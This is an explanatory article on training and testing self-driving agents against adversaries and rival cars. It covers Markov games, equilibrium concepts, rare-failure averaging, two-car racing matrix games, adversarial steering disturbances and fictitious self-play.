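# Training self-driving agents against opponents: competitive games, robustness and reward design

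## Games between driving agents, and the failures that average reward hides

A self-driving agent is a program that controls a car, in a simulator or on a road, by turning what it observes into steering and acceleration. Many researchers build such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the program drives, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher on later drives. In the simplest setup, one agent learns from a fixed scoring rule, and nothing else in the simulation gains from its mistakes. Other setups add agents with their own scores, such as rival racing cars, traffic with its own destinations, or an opponent that earns points when the first car crashes. Training is then a game in the mathematical sense, and how the agent learns to drive depends on who the other players are and what earns them points.

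Researchers set up these games partly to produce skilful driving and partly to find weaknesses that ordinary traffic rarely exposes. The second use is less obvious, because a car that has practised in realistic traffic might not seem to need an opponent as well.

### One driver, then two

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, set out the single-driver problem in its usual form. At each time step the ego, meaning the driving agent whose performance we care about, observes a state: its own position and speed, the vehicles around it, the layout of the road. It then takes an action, which is an acceleration and a steering command. A transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function returns a number, positive for progress along the route and heavily negative for a collision or for leaving the road. The rule that maps observations to actions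 is the ego's policy, usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. 𝔼 is the average over everything random in the drive, including which traffic the car meets. Most of the problems described below come from that average.

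In single-objective training, one agent learns from one fixed reward, and no other agent is rewarded for opposing it. Other cars may be present, but they replay recorded trajectories or follow a fixed rule, so the ego vehicle can treat them as part of the environment.

Once a second agent learns too, the right model is a two-player Markov game. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, define theirs by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule, a reward function for each player, a discount factor and a starting state. The game is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and both players' actions. The second player need not be a car, and in their experiment it is a disturbance on the ego vehicle's own steering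 and acceleration.

Each player i now has its own return, and, as Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, stresses, that return depends on everybody's policy:

$$J_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_i(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right]$$

So the question "which policy is best for the ego?" has no answer until one says what the other player does.

The game is zero-sum if r₁ + r₂ = 0 in every state and for every pair of actions, so that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Without that restriction it is general-sum, and the players' interests may conflict only in part. Both kinds are usually "non-cooperative", which means that each agent maximises its own reward, not that it is hostile. Two commuters who reach the same gap in traffic are in a non-cooperative game, though neither wants a crash. *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Liu,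 Tseng and colleagues, 2023) models road users in this way, as agents that pursue their own interests while taking account of one another. An adversary is an agent that earns some or all of its reward when the ego does badly.

### What counts as a solution

A hypothetical merge shows how the solution concepts differ. Two cars approach a point where two lanes become one, and each can go or yield. A car that yields scores 8 whatever the other does. A car that goes scores 10 if the other yields, but if both go, they crash and each scores −100. The game is general-sum because a crash is bad for both.

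A best response is the policy that earns a player most against a given policy of the other:

$$\mathrm{BR}_1(\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi_1} J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

In the merge, a car's best response is to yield if the other car goes and to go if the other car yields.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by changing its own policy alone:

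$$J_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \ge J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi_1, \text{ and likewise for player 2}$$

The merge has three equilibria. In the first, car one goes and car two yields. In the second, they swap roles. In the third, both cars randomise, each going with a probability of 1 in 55. It is typical for a game to have more than one equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that a discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has a Nash equilibrium but may have several. If two cars have each learned their half of a different equilibrium, they will crash or wait for each other.

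A Stackelberg equilibrium applies when one player commits first and the other responds in its own best interest. The leader chooses with that response in mind:

$$\pi_1^{S} = \arg\max_{\pi_1} J_1\big(\pi_1, \mathrm{BR}_2(\pi_1)\big)$$

(The formula assumes that the follower has only one best response.) A car that has visibly committed to the gap is a leader. The other car's best response is to yield, so the leader gets 10, and the order of moves selects one of the two Nash equilibria. In general, Stackelberg and Nash equilibria differ by more than this selection. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) describes the leader's problem as one optimisation nested inside another, a structure that a Nash equilibrium does not have. Liu and colleagues point out that driving research uses both kinds of game.

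The security value, or maximin value, is the most that a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does:

$$v_1 = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

In the merge, the most a car can guarantee itself is a reward of 8, which it gets by yielding. Any chance of going exposes it to a crash with a driver who goes regardless. Valuing the merge at 8 is pessimistic, because that driver would wreck their own car too, and in a general-sum game the worst opponent may be one who acts against their own interests.

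In a two-player zero-sum game the pessimism is justified, since hurting the ego is precisely what the other player gains from. The concepts also fall together there. The minimax theorem, which Ding states for both one-shot and Markov games, says that the order of the max and the min does not matter once players may randomise. The security value is then also what the ego earns at a Nash equilibrium, and committing first costs nothing. Adversarial training for driving takes this maximin expression as its target: Mei and colleagues write it down, and so does *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), with the single-agent objective beside it for comparison. (Reaching the target would guarantee something only against the opponents that the game allows.)

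### How an average hides a weakness

Suppose that in 1 of 10,000 episodes, another car makes a dangerous cut-in, swerving into the ego car's lane at close range. An episode is one simulated drive from start to finish. Policy A drives briskly. It gets a reward of 10 in a normal episode, but when another car cuts in, it crashes and gets −100. Policy B leaves more room, never crashes and gets 9.95 in every episode.

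| | Normal episode | Episode with a cut-in | Average, cut-in in 1 of 10,000 | Average, cut-in in 1 of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | −100 | 9.989 | −45 |
| Policy B | 9.95 | 9.95 | 9.95 | 9.95 |

Training on ordinary traffic selects A because 9.989 is higher than 9.95. The numbers are invented, but the rarity is plausible. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports that aggressive cut-ins hardly ever appear in logs of naturalistic driving. Ma and colleagues described the mechanism in 2019, writing that even with a large penalty on failures, "the expected reward could still be high due to averaging".

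There are two problems here, and more data fixes only the second. The first is the objective, which would favor A even with unlimited episodes and exact averages. The second is the estimate. A learning algorithm estimates each policy's average from a batch of episodes, and a batch of 4,000 contains 0.4 cut-ins on average. About two batches in three contain none, and in those A scores 10. A single crash lowers A's average only to 9.97, which is still ahead of B. B comes out ahead only when a batch contains at least two cut-ins, which happens about 6% of the time. Even if the crash penalty were raised enough to make B the better policy, most batches would still contain no cut-ins, and so no evidence that B was better.

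*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) states the second problem as a theorem. A neural network learns by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to its parameters would raise the return, and it estimates that gradient from the batch. The rarity r of an event is minus the base-10 logarithm of its probability, so r is 4 for the cut-in. Liu and Feng compare the ordinary estimate with one that keeps only the contributions of the rare events. The variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 10^r times larger, which is a factor of 10,000 for the cut-in. The proof assumes that normal episodes contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the squared size of an episode's contribution is unrelated to whether the episode is a rare one. The first assumption is doubtful for a driver that is still learning to keep its lane, because it learns a lot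 from normal episodes. It fits better once the driver has mastered ordinary driving and only the rare failures are left to fix. Liu and Feng add that every improvement in safety makes the remaining failures rarer, and so harder to learn from.

The same arithmetic applies to testing the finished policy. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that it takes at least 1/ε random episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. A company that wants to show fewer than one crash per 100 million miles must therefore drive at least 100 million miles. They trained a simulated humanoid to keep standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once every 110,000 episodes, so a test of 10,000 random episodes would most likely have found no falls.

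### What an adversary changes

If an adversary controls the other car and cuts in during half the episodes, A's average drops to −45 and B's stays at 9.95. A much less aggressive adversary would also reverse the ranking, because B has the higher average once cut-ins occur in more than 1 episode in 2,200. Three separate effects are at work, and a training method can have one without the others.

The simplest effect of training against an adversary is that rare failures get more weight. The ego vehicle meets the situations that cause them in every batch instead of one batch in three, so the gradient contains a usable signal. An engineer could get this effect without an adversary by scripting cut-ins into half the episodes.

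A script needs somebody who already knows that cut-ins are the problem, though. An adversary searches, and its search aims at the faults of the current policy. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, which introduces a training system called ADV-0, derives what the ideal adversary would do if it had to stay close to realistic traffic:

$$P_{\text{adv}}(y) \propto P_{\text{traffic}}(y)\, \exp\big(-J(\pi, y)/\tau\big)$$

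The formula multiplies the natural probability of each possible behaviour y of the other car by a factor that grows as the ego's return against y falls, and the temperature τ sets how sharply it grows. With τ at about 12, the cut-in against policy A goes from 1 episode in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2. Against policy B it stays at its natural rate, because B earns 9.95 with or without the cut-in and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it more often. If B had some other weakness, the adversary would favour behaviours that exploit that weakness instead.

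Uesato and colleagues compared random testing with a directed search for failures in driving agents that had already been trained. Each agent drove alone on randomly generated tracks in a racing simulator, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. Across five separately trained agents, random testing needed a median of 1,000 episodes to find a track that made the car crash. A search that first predicted which tracks were dangerous needed a median of 5. It had learned the prediction from earlier versions of the same agent, which crashed more often. The method therefore assumes that a finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions, and it would miss a weakness that appeared only late in training.

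Finally, the difficulty rises as the ego improves. Once the ego has learned to survive the simple cut-in, that attack no longer earns the adversary reward, and the adversary has to find another. The adversary must keep learning, because a fixed set of hard scenarios stops being hard once the ego has learned to handle it. ADV-0 therefore keeps updating the model that generates its traffic, and *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* describes a training loop that attacks the most recent version of the policy.

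This third effect is the least automatic. A zero-sum reward gives an adversary no incentive to start gently, and a strong one can win from the first episode. If it finds a cut-in that no driver could survive, A and B both score −100, and their scores no longer show which is better. Mei and colleagues report that in training, the return then tends to be a large penalty whatever the ego does, the gradient carries no useful information, and the policy collapses into excessive caution. They therefore restrict the adversary to scenarios that at least one policy can drive through safely. Ma and colleagues instead give their adversary a bonus for holding its disturbance below the maximum, which makes weak disturbances the better choice while the ego is still weak.

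### What the safer policy costs

Single-objective training was right to choose A, because A scores better on ordinary traffic under the reward it was given. Over 10,000 episodes, A collects 99,890 points and crashes once, while B collects 99,500 points and never crashes. Preferring B means giving up 390 points to avoid one crash, in addition to the 100-point penalty already included in the reward. That may be entirely reasonable, but it is a choice about risk that the designer has to make, however long the agent trains.

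A designer can make the choice through the reward or through the distribution of episodes. If a crash scored below −490, B would score higher on ordinary traffic too, though how large the penalty should be is hard to decide. Training against an adversary that cuts in during half the episodes amounts to optimising for a world in which cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as they are in ordinary traffic. A designer who would hesitate to specify that figure may adopt it without noticing, by leaving the adversary free to cut in that often.

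Worst-case robustness and average performance therefore conflict, at least for policies like these two. Ma and colleagues expect a controller designed around the worst case to be too cautious, so they report average reward and collision rate separately. Mei and colleagues warn that unsolvable attacks in training lower both route completion and efficiency in normal traffic.

The conflict does not always show up in experiments. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares agents trained against ADV-0 with agents trained only on replayed traffic logs, averaging over six learning algorithms. In adversarial traffic, the ADV-0 agents crashed in 28.9% of episodes, compared with 37.4% for the others. They also did better in ordinary replayed traffic, with crashes in 15.9% of episodes compared with 20.9%, and an average reward of 49.6 compared with 42.9.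 They still did better in traffic from three other attack methods that they had not trained on, so their advantage is not only due to familiarity with one opponent.

The crash rates probably explain this. An agent that crashes in a fifth of ordinary episodes is far from the best policy for its reward, and practice at avoiding collisions helps it everywhere. Policy A, by contrast, has nothing left to learn about normal driving. It can survive the cut-in only by leaving more room in the other 9,999 episodes, which lowers its reward by 0.05 points in each.

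## A two-car race solved as a small matrix game

When two neural-network policies train against each other, it is hard to tell whether they have reached an equilibrium. It is easier with planners, which choose manoeuvres by prediction and don't learn from experience. At each moment, a planner lists the manoeuvres open to its car, predicts where each one leads, and picks the best. If both cars choose from finite lists, the next half second of a race can be written as a table of payoffs, and comparing the entries gives the equilibria exactly.

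Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, simulated such a race between two miniature cars, each 12 cm long, on a track of about 18 m. They assumed that neither car gains from a crash, which makes the game general-sum. They warn that planning for the worst possible rival can make a car too defensive to race.

### Trajectories and payoffs

Each car chooses from a library of 129 steady motions, in which it holds its speed and turning rate and so follows a straight line or an arc of a circle. A candidate trajectory consists of three of these motions in a row, each lasting 0.16 seconds, so it covers the next 0.48 seconds. If any motion could follow any other, each car would have more than two million trajectories. Some sequences are ruled out because a real car cannot jump between speeds, but the lists could still be very long. Liniger and Lygeros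 therefore discard every trajectory that leaves the track or makes leaving it unavoidable later.

The basic payoff is progress, the distance along the centre line that the car has reached when the trajectory ends. A trajectory that leaves the track scores −10 instead, whatever the other car does. A collision scores −1. The exact penalties matter little in these games because progress is always positive, so any negative score is worse.

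Liniger and Lygeros define three games from these elements. In the sequential game, a collision penalises only the follower, the car behind. The leader receives its progress payoff whether or not the cars collide. In the cooperative game, a collision penalises both cars. The name refers only to this shared penalty, and each car still maximises its own payoff. The blocking game adds to the cooperative game a bonus w for whichever car is ahead when the trajectories end.

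### Solving the 3-by-3 example

In their first example each car has three trajectories. Number 1 swerves left, number 2 goes straight, and number 3 runs off the track. The leader picks a row and the follower a column. The table combines the two cars' payoff matrices for the cooperative game, with the leader's payoff first, in metres of progress along a short stretch of track:

| | Follower 1: swerves left | Follower 2: straight | Follower 3: off the track |
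|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 1: swerves left | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.86 | 0.83, −10 |
| Leader 2: straight | 0.88, 0.81 | −1, −1 | 0.88, −10 |
| Leader 3: off the track | −10, 0.81 | −10, 0.86 | −10, −10 |

The sequential game differs only in the middle cell, where both cars go straight and collide. The follower still gets −1 there, but the leader gets 0.88.

The sequential game involves little strategic interaction, because nothing the follower does affects the leader. The leader goes straight, for a payoff of 0.88, and the follower's best response is to swerve left, for a payoff of 0.81. The solution is the pair (2,1).

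Checking the matrices cell by cell shows that the cooperative game has two Nash equilibria in which neither car randomises, (2,1) and (1,2). In (2,1), the leader goes straight for 0.88 and the follower swerves left for 0.81. Neither gains by changing alone, because the leader would drop to 0.83 by swerving too and the follower would drop to −1 by going straight too. The same check works for (1,2), where the leader swerves for 0.83 and the follower goes straight for 0.86. Each car does 5 cm better in the equilibrium in which it goes straight.

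As in the merge, a leader that commits first determines the outcome. It commits to going straight, so the follower has to swerve, and the Stackelberg outcome is (2,1).

Without commitment, the cars may aim for different equilibria. If each aims for the one it prefers, they end up at (2,2) and crash. If both swerve, they end up at (1,1), where the leader gets 0.83 and the follower 0.81. This is not an equilibrium, because either car could have gained 5 cm by going straight while the other swerved. Swerving is still the cautious choice, because it guarantees each car at least its (1,1) payoff whatever the other does. Liniger and Lygeros do not compute these security values, but the values follow from the paper's matrices.

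The leader does better by going straight only if it puts the chance of the follower also going straight below about 2.7%. Compared with swerving, going straight gains the leader 0.05 if the follower swerves and loses it 1.83 if the follower does not. There is a third equilibrium, in which both cars randomise and each goes straight about 2.7% of the time. Their average payoffs are then 0.83 and 0.81, no more than they could have guaranteed by swerving.

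### Choosing between several equilibria

Liniger and Lygeros point out that the cars in this example may not reach an equilibrium by repeatedly responding to each other's plans. If both revise at once, each responding to the other's last plan, they alternate between (2,2) and (1,1) forever. If they take turns, they do reach an equilibrium, but which one depends on the starting plans and the order of turns.

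The paper's own remedy is a convention agreed before the race, called "rules of the road". If there are several Nash equilibria, the cars play the one with the highest payoff for the leader. Here that is (2,1), which is also the result of the sequential game and the Stackelberg calculation.

The agreement is not a coincidence. Write aᵢ for the leader's payoff from trajectory i in the sequential game, and bᵢⱼ for the follower's payoff from answering with j. Sequential maximisation picks

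$$i^s = \arg\max_i a_i, \qquad j^s = \arg\max_j b_{i^s,j}$$

Liniger and Lygeros prove that if the follower has a safe reply to the leader's fastest trajectory, the pairs found this way are exactly the Stackelberg equilibria of the cooperative game and, under the rules of the road, exactly its Nash equilibria. The follower avoids the collision, so the leader makes its highest possible progress and has no reason to change. The follower has no reason to change either, because it is already giving its best reply. The proof assumes that the cars affect each other only through collisions, and it also works for any other objective that depends on a car's own trajectory, such as fuel use.

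The theorem also greatly reduces computation. A planner that builds the full cooperative game must compare every trajectory of one car with every trajectory of the other, which can take up to a billion collision checks. Sequential maximisation compares the follower's trajectories with a single trajectory of the leader. In the simulations, collision checking took 1.2 milliseconds on average with sequential maximisation and 337 milliseconds without it.

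If the follower has no safe reply to the leader's fastest trajectory, a weaker result holds. As long as some safe pair of trajectories exists, every Stackelberg equilibrium of the cooperative game is safe and so is at least one Nash equilibrium, but other Nash equilibria may be unsafe. Liniger and Lygeros give an example in which the two cars collide and neither can avoid the crash by changing its own trajectory, because each alternative also hits the other car or leaves the track. Both cars score −1 in that equilibrium but would score 0.87 and 0.89 in a different one.

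### Why a bonus for staying ahead produces blocking

Blocking means giving up some progress to stop the other car from passing. In the second example, the follower has enough speed to overtake. The table gives the payoffs for w = 0.5, with the leader's payoff first. It leaves out each car's fourth trajectory, which runs off the track.

| | Follower 1: stays behind | Follower 2: passes | Follower 3: passes |
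|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 1 | 1.33, 0.81 | −1, −1 | 0.83, 1.36 |
| Leader 2: blocks | 1.35, 0.81 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Leader 3: straight | 1.38, 0.81 | 0.88, 1.40 | −1, −1 |

The leader's trajectory 2 is a curve that would collide with both of the follower's passing moves. If the leader commits to it, the follower has to stay behind, and the leader gets 0.85 metres of progress plus the bonus w for being ahead. If the leader commits to going straight, the follower passes and the leader gets 0.88 metres with no bonus. Blocking therefore gives up 3 cm of progress, and it is the Stackelberg outcome for any w above 0.03. The blocking follows from these payoffs, without anyone having programmed it.

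The bonus does not change the Nash equilibria. With the follower fixed on trajectory 1, the leader gets 1.38 by going straight and 1.35 by blocking. It stays ahead and earns the bonus in both cases, so w cancels out of the comparison. The blocking pair is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, however large w is. It would be one only if every faster trajectory of the leader hit the follower or left the track, and in that case it would be an equilibrium even without the bonus.

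Liniger and Lygeros call (3,2), where the leader goes straight and loses the lead, the unique Nash equilibrium here. In the printed matrices, (1,3) is also a Nash equilibrium, though it gives both cars lower payoffs. Both pairs are also equilibria at w = 0.

So blocking works only if the follower believes the leader's commitment. The leader would gain 3 cm by announcing the block and then driving straight once the follower had dropped back. Liniger and Lygeros noted that a leader in the blocking game could benefit from lying, but they assumed truthful play in their simulations.

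### Replaying the game every 20 milliseconds

A race lasts longer than the 0.48 seconds each game covers, so the cars play over a receding horizon. They solve the game for the full 0.48 seconds, follow only the beginning of the solution, measure where both cars are, and solve it again. In the simulations they did this every 20 milliseconds, while a second controller steered each car along its current plan. The cars can switch leader and follower roles from one game to the next.

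When the game is replayed, a plan that is safe for half a second can end in a state from which no safe plan exists. The textbook protection is to allow only plans that end in states from which both cars can keep driving safely forever. The joint state of two cars has ten dimensions, too many for the standard method of computing that set, so Liniger and Lygeros checked each car against the track but ignored the other car. They also made the collision penalty grow with the overlap between the cars, so that the planner could still rank its options when all of them were bad. If no acceptable plan remained, the car behind braked hard.

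They ran 500 races of 40 seconds, about four laps each, with physically identical cars that started at most 20 cm apart. The cars differed only in how they pruned their trajectories. One entered corners aggressively, while the other braked early and left corners faster. Both played the Stackelberg solution of the game being tested, with w set to 100 for blocking.

| | Sequential | Cooperative | Blocking |
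|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking manoeuvres | 113 | 857 | 414 |
| Races with at least one | 106 | 309 | 220 |
| Races in which the car that started ahead finished ahead | 384 | 292 | 329 |
| Wins, aggressive car / cautious car | 156 / 344 | 412 / 88 | 307 / 193 |
| Collision probability | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.53% |

As intended, the bonus cut overtaking by about half compared with the cooperative game. But the sequential game, which has no such bonus, cut it far more. Its leader ignores the car behind and so never gives way, and Liniger and Lygeros conclude that this seems to be the most effective way to block. The sequential game also had the highest collision rate and, by their account, the deepest collisions.

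By the theorem, the sequential and cooperative games have the same solution whenever the follower has a safe reply to the leader's fastest line. The gap between 113 and 857 overtakes must therefore come from moments when the follower has no safe reply, because the leader then makes room only in the cooperative game. Changing which car is penalized for a crash also reversed the result of the competition. The cautious car won 344 of 500 races under one rule and 88 under the other.

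The collision figures are harder to interpret. Liniger and Lygeros do not say how they calculated the collision probability. It cannot be the share of races with a collision, because 0.54% of 500 races is 2.7 races. If it is the share of time steps, the cars were in contact for about 0.2 seconds in an average race. The three rates are close together and have no error bars, so the ranking on safety is much less certain than the ranking on overtaking.

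### What later race planners changed

Collision checks in the cooperative game took a third of a second on average and nearly two minutes in the worst case, too slow for a plan due every 20 milliseconds. Instead of building the table, many later planners use iterated best response. They optimise one car's trajectory while holding the other's fixed, then swap the cars and repeat. If the process converges, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

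Blocking is worthwhile because it can make the rival yield, but a planner that treats the rival's plan as fixed ignores this effect. *Game Theoretic Planning for Self-Driving Cars in Competitive Scenarios* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) partly accounts for it with a sensitivity term, which estimates how far the rival will yield to avoid a collision. Cars using this planner blocked, faked and overtook when an opening appeared. The tests included two scale-model cars and a full-size car racing a simulated one. Wang, Spica and Schwager (2020) developed a planning method for races among several competitors and tested it by flying four quadrotors.

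Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames*, changed both the payoff and the kind of plan. Their cars lose points for the rival's progress, so a car can gain by slowing its rival even without a bonus for being ahead. They also compared two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In an open-loop equilibrium, each car fixes its whole sequence of controls at the start, as in the matrix game. In a feedback equilibrium, each car fixes a rule for reacting to whatever state arises.

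In their simulations, a car at 40 m/s chased one limited to 30 m/s down a straight. In one set of runs, the chaser assumed that the leader would hold its course and speed, and the chaser's penalty for a collision was ten times the leader's. The chaser took 10.9 seconds on average to pass a leader with an open-loop plan and 14.4 seconds to pass one with a feedback plan. As with the Stackelberg result, this is probably because a feedback leader accounts for the chaser's reactions and can count on it to brake, while an open-loop leader treats the chaser's controls as fixed. Collisions occurred in 6.7% of runs with the feedback leader, compared with 0.4% with the open-loop leader.

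The same experiments included a more realistic race. With equal collision costs, the cars never collided when both used the same kind of equilibrium, but they collided in 10.6% of runs when the leader used an open-loop equilibrium and the chaser used a feedback one.

Planners that search step by step also face the problem of several equilibria, because the starting guess decides which one they reach. Rowold and colleagues start each search from the previous plan, which keeps a car from switching between blocking and giving way several times a second. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020), a robot that shares a space with people computes many equilibria from different starting guesses, checks which one best predicts how the people are moving, and plays its own part of that one. In simulation, this helped the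 robot and the people all do better on their own objectives.

Racing regulations can also make this choice for the drivers. In *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*, Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues (2025) wrote right-of-way rules into the planner. Once the attacking car is within two car lengths and has moved far enough to one side, the defender must leave it room on that side, if there was room to begin with. As in the sequential game, only the attacker has to avoid collisions. Prignoli and colleagues worry that if the defender also had to avoid collisions, an attacker could force it off the racing line.

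In 100 simulated attempts, an attacker that accounted for the rules binding the defender completed 96% of its overtakes, while one that predicted a fixed path for the defender completed 29%. The defender obeyed the rules in every run, so the results show the benefit of modeling a rival correctly but don't cover rivals that break the rules.

Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry (2024) still described research on real-time planning for several cars as limited. *SGTP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a planner that takes 0.095 seconds per plan and has raced up to ten cars in simulation. The planner again uses a finite list of options, sampling 128 control sequences per car. If a safe trajectory is available, it rejects any that leave the track or come too close to another car. In each round, every car responds to the others' plans from the previous round, the same procedure that cycles in the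 3-by-3 example. The planner stops after two rounds and then lets the car it controls respond once more.

Their planner also rewards blocking directly. A car 1 to 8 metres ahead of its rival scores more the better it lines up with that rival, whether or not this keeps the rival back. In Liniger and Lygeros's game, a car blocks only if it predicts that blocking will keep it ahead.

Li and colleagues' car won 40 of 42 three-car races, all without a collision, but its opponents ran the same planner at 90% of its reference speed and without the extra response. In the defensive test, a car with a different planner attacked two cars using Li and colleagues' planner, and only 3.9% of the attacker's wins were free of collisions. Li and colleagues count this as evidence of effective defence, but a collision ended the run, and the average run lasted 12 seconds, compared with 49 when all three cars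 used their planner.

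## An adversary that disturbs the steering: the Stanford lane-change experiment

Liniger and Lygeros could read the equilibria of their race off a table because each car chose from a finite list of options. This doesn't work for a neural network that outputs a steering angle 20 times a second, because it has no such list. Researchers therefore train the two players against each other and hope that they settle on something useful. The best-known method comes from robotics, and its adversary is a force applied to the robot rather than a rival machine.

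In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies that would still work when moved from a simulator to a real machine. Every simulator gets something wrong, such as the friction of the floor or the mass of a limb. They reasoned that such an error acts like an extra force on the machine. Unexpected friction, for example, pushes against the direction of motion. A policy that can handle any push up to some limit should therefore also handle modelling errors, without anyone having to list them.

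Random pushes rarely produce the dangerous cases, so Pinto and colleagues trained a second network to choose the pushes. Its reward is the negative of the ego's, which makes the game zero-sum. The algorithm freezes the adversary and updates the ego several times, then freezes the ego and updates the adversary, and repeats. The designer sets the largest force the adversary may use. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the ego from doing its task.

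They tested the method on five simulated tasks, training 50 policies for each. With no disturbance, their best two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training, and their best "half-cheetah" scored 5,444, compared with 5,093. Scores on the other three tasks were about equal. The policies also generally kept more of their reward when the mass or friction changed after training. Practice against an adversary therefore seemed to do little or no harm to performance, but the same method did much worse on a driving task.

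### A lane change on an empty road

Ma and colleagues simulated a straight three-lane road with no other vehicles. The car starts in the centre lane at 10 m/s, and the simulator picks a target lane at random. Each drive lasts up to 10 seconds, or 200 steps. The driving agent can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² and steer up to 20° either way. The adversary adds a disturbance to both commands of up to 20% of their maximum, or 0.6 m/s² and 4°.

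Most of the ego's reward comes from its position. It earns 3 points per step within 5 cm of the target lane's centre line. Further out, it earns 1 point minus its distance from that line, measured in lane widths. It earns up to half a point for speed and loses a little for hard steering, hard acceleration and pointing far away from the direction of the road. It can earn at most 3.5 points per step. If it leaves the road, it loses 5 points and the drive ends. Ma and colleagues call this a collision, although the car doesn't hit anything.

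They gave the adversary one of two rewards:

$$r_2 = -r_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_2 = -r_1 + r_c$$

The first makes the game zero-sum. The second adds a bonus, r_c, which at each step gives the adversary 3 points if its disturbance to the acceleration is below its limit and another 3 if its disturbance to the steering is. A disturbance at 99% of the limit gets the same bonus as no disturbance. The bonus still discourages strong disturbances, because the adversary draws each one from a bell curve, and values drawn from a curve centred near the limit often exceed it.

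Ma and colleagues call this game semi-competitive. They meant the bonus to make the adversary start gently, but it seems large enough to encourage restraint throughout the drive. A restrained adversary can collect 6 points per step while the ego earns at most 3.5, so the adversary still gains points when the ego drives perfectly. In one test, the ego earned about 400 points per drive. If such a drive lasted all 200 steps, a restrained adversary would net up to 800. Pushing the car off the road earns the adversary 5 points once and ends the bonus.

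On these figures, the adversary scores highest if the ego drives badly for the full 10 seconds without leaving the road. Under the zero-sum reward, the adversary loses points for every good step, so it benefits from ending the drive as soon as it can. The bonus therefore limits the strength of the disturbances and also largely removes the adversary's incentive to cause the failure counted in the safety tests.

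### Why alternating training can go in circles

A smaller game illustrates a problem with training the players in turn. Suppose the ego must choose the left or the right lane, and the adversary must guess which one to block. The ego scores 1 if it gets through and 0 if the adversary blocks it.

If the ego always goes left, the adversary's best response is to block the left lane. The ego then does best to go right, the adversary blocks the right lane, and the ego goes back to the left. Each update is a correct response to the current opponent, but the two policies never converge. Whenever training stops, the ego's policy is to always use one lane, which a new adversary can block every time.

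A policy that picks each lane half the time gets through half the time, whatever the adversary does. No policy can guarantee more, so 1/2 is the value of the game. In a zero-sum game, a policy's exploitability is how far its result against its worst opponent falls below the game's value. It is 1/2 for "always left" and 0 for the even mix. Over a full cycle the ego used each lane equally often, so averaging its policies over the cycle would give the even mix.

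Fictitious play, a method from 1951, uses this. Each player responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far instead of the latest policy. The players still switch lanes, but in two-player zero-sum games their averages converge to an equilibrium. (A later section covers what an equilibrium guarantees.) Convergence can still be slow. If both players start on the left and keep their current lane whenever the opponent has chosen each lane equally often, the ego goes left in 14 of the first 20 rounds. An adversary that always blocked the left lane would stop this average policy 70% of the time.

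### Neural fictitious self-play

A driving policy is too complicated for a simple tally of past choices. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the tally with a neural network. In their method, neural fictitious self-play, each player has two networks. One learns a best response to the opponent, and the other learns the player's own average behaviour. Training repeats these steps:

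1. At the start of each game, the player picks one of its networks to play with. It picks the best-response network 10% of the time and the average network otherwise.
2. The player records what it observed, what it did and what reward it got in a memory of recent play.
3. If it is using the best-response network, it also records its observations and actions in a second memory, which holds a random sample from the whole of training.
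4. The best-response network learns from the recent memory by reinforcement learning. Since the opponent mostly plays its average policy, this amounts to learning a response to that average.
5. The average network learns to imitate the actions in the second memory.

The average network is the one to keep after training. In the two-lane game, the second memory would fill with left and right choices in nearly equal numbers, and the average network would learn to choose each about half the time. The random sampling matters because a memory that held only recent choices would lose the earlier part of the cycle. When Heinrich and Silver tried such a memory on a small poker game, training diverged, whereas with random sampling the players approached a Nash equilibrium.

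Neural networks also slow the process. The two-lane game is the same as Matching Pennies. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that ordinary fictitious play converged on Matching Pennies in 200 iterations, while the neural version needed more than 3,000.

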